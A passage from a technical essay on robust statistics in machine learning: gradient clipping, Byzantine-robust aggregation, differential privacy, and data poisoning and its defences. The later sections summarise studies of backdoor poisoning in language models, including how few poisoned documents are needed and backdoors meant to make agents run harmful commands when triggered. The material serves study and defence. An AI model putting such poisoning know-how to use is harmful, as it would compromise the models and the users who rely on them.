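The influence curve measures the shift in T(F), so it needs an estimator with a single value. A network has many equivalent weight settings, since swapping two hidden units and their connections leaves its output unchanged. If it classifies every training example correctly, no finite weights minimize the cross-entropy. The formula for an M-estimator's influence also divides by the average slope of ψ, which for a network becomes a matrix of second derivatives that often has no inverse. Fujisawa and colleagues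 assume that this matrix is positive definite, and Hu and Ma assume that the best classifiers for clean and noisy data are both unique.

Measuring changes in the network's predictions avoids the problem of equivalent settings, but the predictions still vary randomly. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment, on average 78% of the networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label of a test photo. Networks with different class weights, after a majority vote over nine random starts, agreed 82% of the time. The effect of a single bad example would be hard to detect against variation of this size.

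### Rare but correct examples

A loss that depends only on p_y gives a correct but unusual example the same weight as a mislabeled one with the same p_y. With q = 0.7 and p_y = 0.01, each gets 4% of the weight it would get under cross-entropy.

This also distorts the probabilities that the network learns. Suppose 90% of a group of examples have label A and 10% have label B, and the network can't tell them apart. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives B a probability of 10%. Generalised cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the true shares raised to the power 1/(1 − q), which for q = 0.7 gives B a probability of 0.07%. Mean absolute error is lowest when B gets a probability of zero. This is an improvement if the 10% are mistakes, but if they are cases of a rare disease or a minority opinion, the network gives little or no probability to a label that occurs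 10% of the time.

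## Is gradient clipping a form of bounded-influence estimation?

A robust loss limits the error term of an example's gradient and leaves the position term free. Gradient clipping can limit the whole product. Write gᵢ for the gradient of example i and C for a threshold. Per-example clipping replaces gᵢ by

clip(gᵢ) = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖),

which keeps the direction and shortens the gradient to length C if it is longer. The training program averages the shortened gradients and moves the weights a small step against the average. Training on the full data comes to rest only where

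clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(gₙ) = 0.

This is the equation of an M-estimator whose ψ, here a vector, never exceeds C in length.

In linear regression the gradient is −r·x, so clipping it limits the residual r to ±C/‖x‖. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) describes this as a Huber loss with a separate threshold for each observation. It is also Schweppe's form with w = 1/‖x‖, and with a single coefficient it is the Hampel–Krasker estimator, the most efficient one for its γ*. For the twenty points with a bad one at (100, 100), clipping at C = 1.345 gives a slope of 0.071, while the ordinary Huber loss gave 0.998.

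*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that for any convex loss of a linear predictor, including logistic regression, the clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex loss. For a neural network, there is usually no such loss. A loss's second-derivative matrix must be symmetric, and *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) shows that the derivative matrix of a clipped gradient is symmetric only if the gradient is an eigenvector of the second-derivative matrix of that example's loss. Otherwise, training with clipped gradients doesn't minimise any loss, but the influence curve can still be derived from the equation that sets the sum of the clipped gradients to zero.

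By the general formula for M-estimators, the influence of an example z is

IC(z) = −M⁻¹ · clip(g(z)),

where M is the average derivative of the clipped gradients with respect to the weights. An example with a short gradient contributes its second-derivative matrix H to M. An example with ‖g‖ > C contributes (C/‖g‖)(I − uuᵀ)H, where u = g/‖g‖. The factor I − uuᵀ removes the part along the gradient, because a clipped gradient can turn but can't get longer. Without clipping, the formula is minus the inverse of the average H times the gradient, which *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) derives in a study of networks.

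Clipping therefore gives γ* ≤ C/m, where m is the smallest factor by which M stretches any vector. The bound is finite whenever m isn't zero, but it can be too large to be useful.

### Flat directions

Suppose a linear regression has two independent inputs, one equal to ±1 and the other to ±0.01, with standard normal errors and a clipping threshold of C = 1. The gradient of a good observation points almost entirely along the first coefficient, so after clipping, its component along the second is at most 0.01 in size. A bad observation with inputs (0, 1) and a very large y has a clipped gradient of size 1 along the second coefficient.

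Here γ* is about 14,600. If 0.5% of the data are bad in this way, the second coefficient moves by 79, which changes the predictions for good observations by 0.79 standard deviations of the error. If 1% are bad, the good observations can't balance the pull, and the coefficient can go to infinity. The Hampel–Krasker estimator uses a matrix A to rescale the inputs before the cut-off, which ordinary clipping does not do. In a large network M often has no inverse, and then C does not limit how far a few bad examples can move the weights.

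### The missing recentring

Hampel's optimal estimator subtracts a constant a so that ψ averages to zero under the model, but gradient clipping does not include this correction. For example, suppose waiting times are exponential with mean 1, and maximum likelihood is used to estimate the mean θ with each gradient (x − θ)/θ² clipped at C = 1. As the sample grows, the estimate converges to 0.744 instead of 1. Clipping causes no such bias in a linear regression with symmetric errors, because the parts it removes cancel.

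In classification, clipping makes the model underestimate the probability of rare labels. Take again a group with 90% label A and 10% label B, fitted by a model with a single adjustable logit. If p is the probability the model gives A, the A examples have gradients of size 1 − p and the B examples have gradients of size p. With C = 0.5, the clipped gradients balance when 0.9·(1 − p) = 0.1·0.5, so the model gives B a probability of 5.6%. With C = 0.1, it gives B 1.1%.

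*Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) notes that a clipped maximum likelihood estimator is usually inconsistent, and its simulations show a bias that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. It instead proposes a loss that has bounded gradients, for instance through Mallows weights, and includes the correction needed for consistency.

The same limit appears in theory for heavy-tailed gradients. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, bound the bias of one clipped step. If individual gradients have variance σ² and their average has norm at most C/2, clipping at C shifts the average by at most σ²/(2C). They also prove that a fixed C leaves an error that more steps can't remove. To remove it, C must grow with the planned number of steps K, on the order of √K when the variance is finite. Chakraborty and colleagues' truncated mean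 had the same problem.

### Many small steps

The equation describes where training ends, but most networks stop earlier. Suppose each step uses all n examples and multiplies the averaged gradient by a learning rate η. One example then contributes at most ηC/n to a step. In a direction where the loss has curvature m, every later step shrinks an existing displacement by the factor 1 − ηm, so the contributions add up to at most

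C/(nm),

which is the bound on the influence curve divided by n.

The example's effect can take many steps to reach its limit. With n = 50,000, C = 1, η = 0.1 and m = 0.0001, the limit is 0.2. After 1,000 steps the example has moved the weights by at most 0.002, and after 100,000 steps by about 0.13. Stopping early therefore limits influence in flat directions, where the influence curve is largest.

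A network's loss can also curve downwards in some directions, and each step then enlarges any displacement along them. With m = −0.01, the displacement grows by a factor of 1.001 per step, or about 22,000 over 10,000 steps if the curvature stays the same. In that case, bounding each step does not bound the final weights.

### Clipping the batch average

Most training programs instead clip the gradient after averaging. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) notes that this usually suffices outside private training. The practice came from recurrent networks, whose gradients sometimes explode, and Nekrasova and colleagues list GPT-3 and LLaMA among the models trained with it.

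Clipping the average gradient limits the length of the step but not one example's share of it. Suppose 99 examples in a batch have gradient 0.1 and one has −100,000. The average is about −1,000, and clipping it at 1 gives −1, so the one bad example still determines the step's direction. Clipping each example's gradient at 1 before averaging gives (9.9 − 1)/100 = 0.089, which has the same sign as the other 99 gradients.

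Batch clipping does help if such examples are rare. If one batch in 500 contains a bad example, the other 499 steps outweigh that batch's step, whereas without clipping it would undo all of them. If 1% of the data are bad, a batch of 100 contains one bad example on average, and most steps go the wrong way.

### Does clipping help against wrong labels?

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, gave a mostly negative answer. For a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, they show that clipping turns the logistic loss into a Huberised one, which becomes a straight line once its slope reaches a threshold. That loss is still convex and unbounded, so a badly misclassified example still contributes a gradient of constant size. They then use a known construction to show that, on some linearly separable data, flipping labels at random makes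 the classifier that minimises this loss no better than guessing.

The construction is a worst case, and they say that real data and networks are unlikely to fail so badly. As a remedy, they instead clip the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p, the probability of the given label. This derivative has size 1/p, and capping it at τ makes the loss a straight line in p when p is below 1/τ. The error term becomes the cross-entropy one multiplied by min(1, τp), so it falls towards zero as p does. This "partially Huberised" loss is therefore redescending, like generalised cross-entropy.

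They trained networks on photos with some labels replaced at random. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Data and method | Clean | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 92.4 | 72.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 |
| With gradient clipping | 88.3 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| Partially Huberised | 91.6 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
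| Cross-entropy | 66.6 | 49.7 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| With gradient clipping | 28.8 | 20.6 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Partially Huberised | 66.2 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 18.5 |

Clipping lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. But the experiment used batch clipping, and only at the low threshold of 0.1. Accuracy on clean labels fell from 66.6% to 28.8%, which suggests that clipping mainly slowed training down. The experiment provides little evidence about per-example clipping.

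*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports a more favourable result for training that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. With 30% of the labels wrong, clipping raised test accuracy from 68.1% to 73.7%, and it shortened the gradients of mislabelled examples significantly more often than those of correctly labelled ones. The gain disappeared when more than 50% of the labels were wrong, because clipping then shortened the gradients of correctly labelled examples too.

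The partially Huberised loss has its own weakness, which later tests exposed. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, observed that the gradients of clean and mislabelled examples shift during training, so no fixed τ suits all of it. At each step their method fits two normal distributions to the cross-entropy values, one for presumably clean examples and one for presumably wrong ones. It then picks the τ that holds the ratio of wrong to clean gradients at a preset level. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under four kinds of noise:

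| Loss | Uniform, 50% | Class-dependent | Photo-dependent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Fixed τ | 84.6 | 59.0 | 44.2 | 79.8 |
| Moving τ | 85.2 | 81.5 | 78.3 | 81.5 |

With a fixed τ, the loss did worse than plain cross-entropy when the errors followed a pattern. The moving threshold corrected this on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise it scored 45.4%, against 45.3% for cross-entropy. On 50 classes of photos collected from the web, it scored 70.3%, against 68.5%.

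### Gradients from many machines

In distributed training, outliers can come from a whole machine rather than a single example. Each of n machines computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a server. If f of the machines are faulty or hostile, they can send any vector, and a single one can move the average arbitrarily far. The server therefore needs a robust estimator of the centre of the n vectors, called an aggregator.

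The **coordinate-wise median** takes the median of each coordinate separately. The **trimmed mean** drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to the vectors. **Centred clipping** starts from a guess v and repeats

v ← v + average of clip(xᵢ − v),

where xᵢ is the vector from machine i and the threshold is now called τ. Each repetition is a step of gradient descent on the Huber loss of the distances ‖xᵢ − v‖, so centred clipping computes a Huber estimate in many dimensions. If ten machines sent the ten sleep differences, starting from the median of 1.3 with τ = 0.89 would give 1.36 after one step and end at the Huber estimate of 1.38.

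Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, compare aggregators by a number ν. Whatever the faulty machines send, the squared distance between the aggregator's output and the average of the honest vectors is at most ν times the honest vectors' variance. They also give a rule for τ that doesn't require knowing that variance, which is to set τ at each step to the distance of the 2f-th farthest vector. With this rule the Huber aggregator has ν = 2f/(n − 3f). The table shows values computed from their formulas, except that for the trimmed mean it uses the formula from Wang, Sheng and colleagues, which gives a smaller ν.

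| Aggregator | ν with 10% faulty | ν with 25% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any aggregator | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Huber | 0.29 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 4.5 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 5.1 | 9 |

The guaranteed ν is 4 for both medians even with no faulty machines, because the median of skewed honest vectors can lie far from their average.

A finite ν is not enough for accurate training, because honest machines often hold different data, such as photos from different users, and their gradients then disagree even at the best weights. Gaucher and colleagues quote a lower limit on the final error that, in the simplest case, is proportional to this disagreement and to f/(n − 2f). More training can't reduce the error below this limit. If the disagreement also grows with the length of the average gradient, the largest share of faulty machines that any method can tolerate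 falls below one half. This happens because the server can't distinguish a faulty machine from an honest one with unusual data, the same ambiguity that affected the biweight's zeros.

### A redescending aggregator

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, study what this does to the Huber aggregator. Suppose the honest vectors lie at distance G from their average, a fraction δ of all vectors are bad and far away in one direction, and the server starts at the honest average. With τ set by the formula in their theory, the next step moves the server away from that average by √(δ(1 − δ))·G, or 0.3G when 10% of the vectors are bad. If the honest machines all agree, G is zero and so is the bias. Otherwise the error recurs in every training round and builds up.

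Their replacement uses a truncated quadratic loss, which is x²/2 up to τ and constant beyond. The aggregator averages the differences xᵢ − v as centred clipping does, but sets those longer than τ to zero. This hard cut-off had infinite κ* for a single centre, so vectors at a distance of about τ from v can make the aggregator unstable.

Wang and colleagues tried six kinds of attack, with six of 20 machines faulty on handwritten digits and four of 25 on CIFAR-10. The table shows each aggregator's lowest accuracy across the attacks. Guessing gives about 10%.

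| Aggregator | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 9.6 | 53.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4 | 46.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8 | 51.2 |
| Huber | 9.8 | 42.2 |
| Truncated quadratic | 93.4 | 68.2 |

The Huber aggregator failed when attackers sent large vectors pointing the wrong way. When they sent vectors within the honest range, it did slightly better than the truncated quadratic, scoring 95.1% against 93.4% on the digits. A Huber estimator and a biweight differ in the same way.

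The theory doesn't explain the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for both aggregators, ν = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))). This is finite for any δ below one half, but at δ = 10% it is 1.0, looser than Gaucher and colleagues' 0.29. When honest gradients differ strongly, Gaucher and colleagues' guarantee for training requires ν below 1, which for the Huber aggregator means more than five machines for every faulty one. The Huber aggregator did badly both in the digits experiment, which doesn't meet this condition, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which does. However, the guarantee assumes a convex loss, and the losses of the networks in these experiments aren't convex.

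### Privacy and γ*

Differential privacy is a guarantee that one person's data barely change the output of a computation. The computation has to be random. It satisfies the guarantee at level εₚ if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^εₚ. (The subscript separates this number from the fraction of bad data.)

Chakraborty and colleagues' worst-case stability, β, is the most that replacing one observation can move an estimate, over all data sets. They point out that the privacy literature calls this global sensitivity. If noise with density e^(−|x|/s)/(2s) is added to the estimate, moving the estimate by β changes the density of the result at any point by a factor of at most e^(β/s), so s = β/εₚ gives εₚ-differential privacy.

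If a program first clips the ten sleep differences to the range from 0 to 5 hours, their mean has β = 0.5 hours. At εₚ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71 hours, which is larger than the mean's standard error of 0.39 hours. With 1,000 patients, the noise's standard deviation would be 0.007 hours.

The median seems ideal for this, since one observation usually moves it so little. But β covers every possible data set, and for the median it has no limit. In 2009 Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei showed that robust estimators are nevertheless a good starting point, with a method they called propose-test-release:

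1. Propose a limit on how far one replaced observation can move the estimate.
2. Count how many observations someone would have to change before the limit failed for this data set, and add noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is large, release the estimate with noise scaled to the proposed limit. Otherwise release nothing.

One person can change the count by at most 1, so the test reveals little about any individual. The test can be wrong, so the guarantee allows a small probability of failure.

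In a large sample that follows the model, replacing one observation moves an estimate by at most about 2γ*/n. Ideally, then, the noise would have scale 2γ*/(nεₚ), and n times the mean squared error would be

V + 8γ*²/(nεₚ²).

This has the same form as V + r²γ*², the criterion for contamination that shrinks like r/√n, so the most efficient estimators for a given γ* are also best here. For the Huber estimator with k = 1.5 and εₚ = 1, the noise adds 23% to the squared error with 100 observations and 2.3% with 1,000. Real methods need somewhat more noise, because they must also work when the data don't follow the model.

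### Private training

Nobody knows the global sensitivity of a trained network, so private training protects each step instead. Each step draws a random group of examples, clips each example's gradient to length at most C, and adds the clipped gradients together. It then adds normal noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation proportional to C, and divides by the size of the group to get the update. Replacing one example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most 2C, whatever the network or the data.

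The noise added in private training addresses two of clipping's gaps. Flat directions and long training can still magnify one example's effect, but the noise has already hidden that effect before later steps act on it. However, the privacy loss adds up over the steps. Private training also still clips without recentring, so it inherits the bias.

The noise is also a problem in high dimensions. With a million weights, groups of 1,000 and noise of standard deviation C per coordinate, the noise in the averaged gradient has length about C, the maximum possible length of an average of clipped gradients. For regression, *Adapting to noise tails in private linear regression* (2026) uses noisy clipped gradient steps to minimize the Huber loss, so the same bounded gradients help with both heavy-tailed errors and privacy.

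### A group of bad examples

Differential privacy also limits the damage from deliberately bad data, because it bounds the effect of any one record on the output. Replacing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^εₚ, so replacing m records one at a time changes it by a factor of at most e^(mεₚ).

Suppose a harmful result has a probability of one in a thousand when all the data are good. At εₚ = 1, one bad example can raise that probability to at most 0.27%, and six can raise it to at most 40%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100% and so no longer limits the probability. Seven examples are 0.014% of a data set of 50,000, while the median tolerates bad values in almost half the data.

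A smaller εₚ extends the guarantee to larger groups. To keep the total factor at e for 1% of 50,000 examples, εₚ has to be 0.002. For the mean of values between −r and r, the noise then has scale 0.02r. Replacing 1% of the values can also move the mean by at most 0.02r. Privacy at this level therefore leaves the mean as vulnerable as before, and hides the shift by adding noise to everyone's estimate.

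## Do these methods stop an attacker who adapts?

An attacker, unlike someone who misreads a dial, may know which estimator the analyst will use and may also have seen the data. The guarantees of robust methods depend on how much of this knowledge they allow the attacker to have.

Random errors are the mildest case because they affect observations by chance and often cancel. Huber's 1964 game and the theorem about the mean absolute error both relied on this, but an attacker has no reason to spread errors evenly.

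In Huber's contamination model, the bad values can be as harmful as possible, but chance decides which observations they replace. Under adaptive contamination, an adversary who knows the estimator looks at the whole clean sample, chooses a fraction ε of the observations, and replaces them with any values. The adversary's extra power comes from choosing which observations to delete. To push an estimate up, the adversary replaces the lowest good values with very high ones.

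For normal data, the median of the corrupted sample then falls where the good data's distribution function equals ½ + ε, so the worst shift is Φ⁻¹(½ + ε) standard deviations. The table gives this shift and the corresponding shift for a Huber estimator with k = 1.5 and known scale.

| Bad data | Median, Huber's model | Median, adaptive | Huber estimator, Huber's model | Huber estimator, adaptive |
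|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

The shift doubles for small ε, because replacing a chosen observation has up to twice the influence of adding one. Maximum-bias curves therefore need recalculating for an adaptive adversary. Differential privacy and Donoho and Huber's breakdown point apply without change, because both already allow for any replacement.

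### The trimmed mean

Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved a guarantee for adaptive contamination that doesn't assume normal data. The analyst picks a failure probability α and drops

k = ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/α)⌉

observations from each end, where the brackets round down and up. If the good data have standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − α the error of the trimmed mean is at most a constant times

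σ√ε + σ√(log(4/α)/n),

provided the trimming leaves enough of the sample. With 1,000 observations, 5% bad data and α = 1%, the analyst drops 56 values from each end. The two terms are then 0.22σ and 0.08σ. More data shrinks only the sampling term.

No estimator can improve on the √ε bias term by more than a constant factor. Suppose a fraction ε of the good data equals σ/√ε and the rest is zero, so the mean is σ√ε. An adversary who replaces the large values with zeros leaves a sample of all zeros, exactly what uncorrupted data from a distribution fixed at zero would give. The bias term is smaller when the tails are lighter. If the average p-th power of the deviations is finite, it shrinks to the order of ε^(1 − 1/p), and for normal data it is about ε√log(1/ε).

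The analyst has to know ε to choose k. Oliveira and colleagues consider the dependence on α unavoidable, but they leave open whether an estimator could work without knowing ε.

### Many dimensions

So far each data point has been a single number. Suppose instead that the data are vectors with d = 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and that 10% of them are bad and all equal to (1, 1, …, 1). No single coordinate of a bad vector looks odd. A bad vector has length 100, and a typical good vector's length is very close to that.

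The mean moves by 0.1 in each coordinate, for a total distance of 10. The coordinate-wise median does worse, moving by 0.14 in each coordinate, for a total distance of 14. In general, the error of the coordinate-wise median grows like √d. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) lists the same growth for the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

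The bad vectors do stand out in one respect. Project every vector onto the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The good projections have variance 1, but the whole data set has variance 901, because a tenth of it sits 100 away from the rest. The same thing must happen whenever a small group moves the mean a long way. If a fraction ε of bad vectors shifts the mean by Δ, their own average lies Δ/ε from the good average, and this alone adds (1 − ε)Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. So if no direction has variance above ξ,

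Δ ≤ √(ξε/(1 − ε)),

and d doesn't appear. Spectral filtering uses this fact:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current vectors, and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold ξ, a constant of up to nine times the largest variance of the good data, return the mean.
3. Otherwise project the vectors onto that direction, and remove or down-weight those far from the average projection.
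4. Go back to the start.

Step 3 also removes some good vectors, but not many. When ε is below 1/12 and the variance is more than nine times that of the good data, the good vectors account for less than a fifth of the total squared distance along that direction. If each vector loses weight in proportion to its squared distance, the bad vectors lose more than four times as much weight in total as the good ones. With 5% bad data and a threshold of nine, the inequality limits the remaining shift to 0.69 standard deviations, plus a small shift from the lost good vectors. The coordinate-wise median can shift by 0.066√d standard deviations, which exceeds 0.69 once d is above about 110.

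The theory in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that ε < 1/12 and that the good vectors are stable, meaning that dropping any 5ε fraction of them barely moves their mean. Ordinary filtering also needs an estimate of the good data's variance to set its threshold.

### An attack on filtering, and a reply

The covariance matrix of a million-parameter network has 10¹² entries, and an exact search for its direction of greatest variance takes time proportional to d³, where d is the number of parameters. Practical versions of filtering therefore cut the vectors into short chunks and filter each chunk separately. HIDRA, an attack by Choudhary and colleagues, produces nearly the largest bias that filtering allows in every chunk at once. With a million parameters in chunks of 1,000, the total bias is √1000 ≈ 32 times the bias in one chunk,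 so for a fixed chunk size the error again grows like √d.

In several experiments with a fifth of the vectors corrupted, the attack lowered accuracy from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5%. The guarantee for filtering was mathematically correct, but it didn't cover the version that was practical to run.

RandEigen, an algorithm by Lee and colleagues, doesn't need chunks. It approximates the main direction with a fast randomised search that multiplies vectors by the covariance matrix without storing the matrix, so its running time grows almost in proportion to nd. It also replaces the fixed threshold, which an attacker could aim just below, with a check on whether the variance has stopped falling. It ran about 15 times as fast as earlier filtering with 1,000 dimensions and over 300 times as fast with more than 8,000. It stopped ten attacks, including HIDRA,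 in experiments with up to 20% corruption. When there was no attack, it reduced accuracy by at most 2 points.

Lee and colleagues caution that limiting the bias of each averaged gradient doesn't rule out an attack that moves each training step only a little and still reaches its goal.

### Poisoned data sets

Most attackers can't send gradients directly. They can only add examples to the training data.

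Filtering works here too, if one applies it to each example's gradient. Sever, an algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, trains a model on all the data, computes these gradients at the fitted weights, and finds the direction in which they vary most. It removes the examples furthest out in that direction, retrains, and repeats until no examples stand out. It assumes that the good examples' gradients have limited variance.

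The twenty-point regression with a bad point at (100, 100) shows why it is better to filter gradients than residuals. The bad point has the smallest residual after a least-squares fit, but its gradient has size 19, compared with 1 for each good point, so Sever would remove it at once.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied attackers who add points to the training data of a linear regression, choosing both the inputs and the output within the range of the real data. The attacks searched for the points that would most increase the error on clean data, and raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 155.7. In a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the attacks changed the doses of three quarters of the patients by 93% on average.

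Huber regression did badly, as expected when the attacker controls the inputs. The paper's defence, TRIM, fits the model, keeps the points with the smallest residuals, refits, and repeats until the selection stops changing, much like the fast algorithm for least trimmed squares. Its error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, an improvement on Huber regression by a factor of 1,295.

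Trimming by residual still depends on the initial fit. If it started from the least-squares fit to those twenty points, it would keep the bad point. An attacker can try to cause this.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested adaptive attacks on linear classifiers against five defences that delete suspicious points before training. The defences judged points by distance from the centre of their class, distance along the line between the two centres, training loss, distance from the subspace that holds most of the data, or distance to their nearest neighbours. Existing attacks failed against these defences. With 3% added data, attacks that took the defences into account raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

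Poisoned points in a tight cluster look normal to a detector based on neighbours, which is another case of masking. Poisoned points can also have low loss under the model they corrupt, so deleting high-loss points doesn't catch them. The experiment assumed a strong attacker, who knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues argue that defenders should still plan for such an attacker, and that testing a defence only against attacks that ignore it gives a false sense of security.

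### Backdoors

Unlike these attackers, who wanted a worse model, a backdoor attacker wants a model that behaves normally except when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also determined success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

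A bound on influence fails to rule this out because clean data contain no information about the trigger, even though a fraction of 0.0000016 seems too small to matter if the estimate moves by at most εγ*.

In a simple model, the log-odds of producing gibberish are −5 + w·z, where z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight w starts at zero. Clean examples have z = 0, so their gradient with respect to w is zero and they never change it. Each poisoned example raises w by 0.04 times the probability the model still gives to normal text. When the trigger is present, the probability of gibberish is 22% after 100 poisoned examples, 79% after 250 and 93% after 500. These counts depend on the constants chosen, but not on the amount of clean data.

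The average slope matrix M is zero in the direction of w, so γ* is infinite. Per-example clipping doesn't help, because it limits each push, here to 0.04, but 250 pushes in the same direction add up. Differential privacy would cover a group of 250 documents, but keeping the total factor at e would require εₚ = 0.004.

A small shift in the weights can be enough to create a backdoor if the trigger is strong. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a model with two normally distributed classes, in which the attacker adds a trigger of strength a to a fraction π of one class and changes their labels. In a linear classifier, this tilts the weights by an amount proportional to πa, and an influence bound limits that tilt. But the attacker multiplies the tilt by a again when presenting the trigger, so the effect grows like πa². To get the same effect with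 a hundredth of the poisoned data, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a quadratic feature, the effect grows like πa⁴, and the trigger only needs to be 3.2 times as strong. Accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to π².

Performance on clean data is therefore a poor way to detect poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) derives the same quadratic rise in clean loss for any smooth loss with a well-defined minimum. The weights move in proportion to the poisoned share ε, as the influence curve predicts, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of that move. In the paper's own pretraining runs, however, the loss on clean text rose as a non-integer power of ε. One explanation the paper offers is a truncation threshold that adapts to the poison when the data have heavy tails. In the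 simplest case this gives a rise of order ε^(2 − 2/q), where q measures the tail, which is the square of the trimmed mean's bias under adaptive contamination.

### What happened when others tried it

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned data before the defender inspects it.

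Across 161 fine-tuning runs, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor for harmful tool use, even when they made up nearly half the data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of them poisoned to plant a backdoor meant to make an agent run a harmful command. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The table shows how often an agent ran the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts after all the clean training, for two kinds of trigger.

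| Model size | Everyday text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. The poison was about 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. The largest model still showed some effect at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or half a million tokens.

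By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models kept less of a poisoning effect after instruction tuning. The experiment planted opinions instead of triggers, by adding comments to public discussions. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. These models are much smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest. The results may also differ because clean data can contradict a planted opinion but never contain a trigger.

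### Finding the poisoned examples

Robust statistical methods target examples that fit badly, but backdoor examples often fit very well. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a network learns them more easily than ordinary ones, so after training most of the examples with low loss are poisoned. TRIM would keep them, and a redescending loss would favour them. The proposed defence exploits this by deliberately training a strongly backdoored model and using it to identify the examples to remove.

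Other filters, such as spectral signatures, look for unusual directions in a network's internal features. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this method, which is similar to filtering gradients. Deleting a fixed share of suspicious data can fail. In a test of *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combine images and text, removing a fixed 5% left the attack working 97.6% of the time. TraceGuard adapts the amount it removes, but it can still miss small sets of poisoned examples.

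*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) gives a more hopeful result about what a defender could learn in principle. It studied triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. To learn the trigger, the defender needed at least as many labelled examples as the attacker needed poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, but not many more. This result is of little use to a defender who has no labelled examples.

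### Guarantees by voting

All these filters can fail against an attacker who anticipates them. Voting gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the bad examples look like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes the basic method:

1. Use a fixed hash function (a rule that assigns each example to a group from its content alone) to split the training data into k parts.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
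3. Let the k classifiers vote on each new input.

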